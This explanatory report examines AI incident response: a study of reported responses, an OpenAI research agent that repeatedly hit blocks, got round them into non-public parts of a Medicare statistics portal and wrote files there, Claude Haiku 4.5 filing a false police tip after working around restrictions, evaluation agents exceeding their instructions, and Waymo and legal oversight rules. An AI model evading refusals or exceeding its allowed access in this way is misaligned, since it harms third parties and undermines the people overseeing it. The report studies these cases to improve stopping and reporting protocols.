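In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses to AI incidents from news articles, one for each of 9,705 entries in three databases. They could classify 6,893 of the entries.

Popchanovska and colleagues found risk controls that an existing MIT list did not cover, so they added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory actions, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. The new categories made up between 37 and 42 percent of the labels, depending on the database. They treat denial as a hazard in itself because it can delay the information that regulators, courts and the public need to act.

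The study records what newspapers said organisations did, so it does not establish whether an organisation carried out a promised response or whether the response helped. News articles also tend to cover the lawsuit or apology that comes weeks later, and seldom report who halted the system in the first hour. Protocol writers can use the taxonomy as a reminder to plan for regulators and compensation, but not as evidence of which early actions work.

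### The Medicare portal: 83 days to an email

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team used an internal model as an agent to research public spending on medicines. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way round the blocks (*Press conference*, transcript, 2026). It got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to the server. He said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal information.

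The government learned of this in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time.

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach, or did so near the end of this period |
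| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 11 September | 35 hours | OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, checked that the weakness was real |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The news travelled to the prime minister's office |

The longest delay was in noticing the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier activity after an incident in July. In that incident, OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their cyber capabilities (Australian Signals Directorate, July 2026). The review covered billions of runs. Without the July incident, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the breach.

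A simple trigger could have worked much sooner. The agent met repeated refusals before it broke in, and software can count refusals without understanding them. A rule might end the run and page a person after five refusals from one website. Most of these stops would be needless, because many websites refuse automated visitors for harmless reasons. But ending a research run does very little harm, so by the earlier reasoning, even a small chance of a break-in would justify stopping.

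The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account. Waiting was the same mistake as insisting on a diagnosis before stopping a pump, because Services Australia could close the hole without knowing why the agent had broken in. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner, and it apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

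Developers do have a reason to be careful. If they sent out a warning about every suspicious run among billions, agencies would soon treat the warnings as noise. That argues for a threshold, such as evidence that an agent ran commands on someone else's server. It doesn't justify waiting for the full story once a case has passed the threshold. An invented rule could read:

> WHEN a log shows that an agent entered a system without permission, the security lead phones that system's owner within 24 hours. The lead gives the time, the address and what the agent did, and says what is still unknown. The lead sends the full account later.

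The phone call matters because OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and the message arrived at 2:42 a.m. Albanese objected to both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. He set up a taskforce to examine whether the government's processes suited such incidents. An agency can publish a phone number that someone answers at night, and occasionally test whether a report sent to its public inbox reaches the right team.

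OpenAI has since promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). How much the task force helps will depend on whether it has a deadline for passing on bad news and a tested contact at each agency.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed a smaller case in October 2026. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic said that this and similar incidents had minimal effects, and that in most of them the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

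As with the Medicare breach, the agent was not working for a customer. Companies tend to write protocols for their products and treat tests as practice, but an agent on the live internet can affect strangers even during a test. Government testers have had the same weakness. Scientific American reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring its agents in real time during an evaluation in which some went beyond their instructions. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which made it even more important for someone to watch them.

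Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a good default action because it protects against failures nobody has thought of yet. However, a model tested offline may behave differently online, so developers will eventually want to restore access. They will then need conditions for restarting, such as having a monitor that has caught planted violations in a trial.

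### Driverless cars: Waymo's freeway suspension

Having a driver on board to take over is less protection than it appears. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when his car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. The car's Autopilot had been steering for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system regularly for months without trouble.

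Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver, so the car and the company have to handle every step from noticing to confirming. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

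Like the wiki's moderators, the patrol officers could see what was going wrong but were not the operators. A driverless car's protocol needs either a signal that an officer can give from the roadside and that the car obeys at once, or a phone line to staff who can stop the car within seconds. If the line takes two minutes to answer, a car rolling towards a road crew may reach them before anyone can stop it.

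Several cars made the same mistake because they run the same software. When a human driver enters a closed road, the next driver may well see the cones and turn away. But one driverless car's error is evidence that others in the fleet could make it too, so the trigger should apply to the whole fleet. When one car enters a closure, the company could route every other car around that stretch of road until someone has looked at what happened. The detour adds a few minutes to each trip, so weak evidence is enough to justify it.

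Suspending freeway rides while keeping city service was a sensible compromise. The cars still gave more than half a million rides a week, and by Waymo's own calculation, based on more than 270 million driverless miles, they had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is roughly right, taking every car off the road would have sent passengers back to more dangerous vehicles, and a decision about whether to stop should take that into account. But closed freeways with workers on them are so rare that they barely affect the average, so it can't show how the cars handle them.

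By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and did not yet have a fix for one of them. Without a fix, the conditions for restart matter most, because a company losing freeway fares every day has a strong reason to accept a partial fix. It would help if Waymo and the state agreed in advance on a test, such as a set number of staged closures that the cars must handle without error.

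### What the law requires

Rules on human oversight focus more on whether people can stop a system than on when they should. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure so that the system can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state for any particular system or set a time limit.

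The Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that using the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This last duty is close to a trigger, but it is still a discretion clause because it depends on the deployer's judgement of the risk.

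Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements for providers into questions that developers can answer. They found that the Act gives limited operational guidance. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model may also be unable to get the technical information it needs. The employer using the tool then struggles to oversee it, and an overseer with a stop button may have no way of knowing when to press it.

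None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Many agents, including one that tidies addresses, will probably fall outside the high-risk category even then.

The United States Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires the controls of autonomous weapons to give operators "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating the system's functions, along with feedback on its status. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. The Act has no equivalent to this default action.

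| Item | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to think that use presents a risk | The engagement exceeds the intended time or area |
| Decision owner | People the deployer appoints | Commanders and trained operators |
| Action | Stop button or similar procedure | Deactivation |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | The intended time for the engagement |
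| Default action | None | End the engagement or ask an operator |
| Confirmation | Not specified | Feedback on the system's status |
| Restart | Not specified for deployers | New tests after changes to the system |

The directive leaves the figures to each weapon's designers and commanders. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without defining them. General rules can hardly be more specific, since no single number would suit both a missile interceptor and a slow underwater drone. But the designers must supply the number, and outsiders usually can't check whether they did.

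Reporting deadlines have the same weakness as the pipeline rule, because the clock starts only when the company becomes aware of the problem. The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days from that point to report a serious incident. The Medicare case falls outside the Act, but a similar limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI became aware of the incident. Such a rule can even reward a company for not looking for incidents, unless another rule requires it to look.

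### What developers have published

AI developers' public plans concentrate on a different kind of emergency. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to internal procedures for three situations: pausing training when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, responding to a security breach involving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and dealing with severe failures of a released model's safeguards. It also promised exercises to practise the procedures. The three situations don't include an agent breaking into somebody's website during a test. The policy does not reproduce the procedures, so an outsider can't see their triggers or deadlines.

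Specialists seem to regard this work as unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked possible improvements. They ranked frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, but a shared playbook is cheap, and it is hard to see who would profit much from recommending one.

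Developers have good reasons to keep some details of their protocols private. A published list of triggers would help an attacker stay just below them, and the name of the person who can shut down a model would help someone impersonate her. Neither reason applies to test results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), counts losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" as a loss of control. A developer could test that ability in unannounced drills and publish how long its staff took to halt an agent, revoke its access and find every copy, including the times from the slowest drill.
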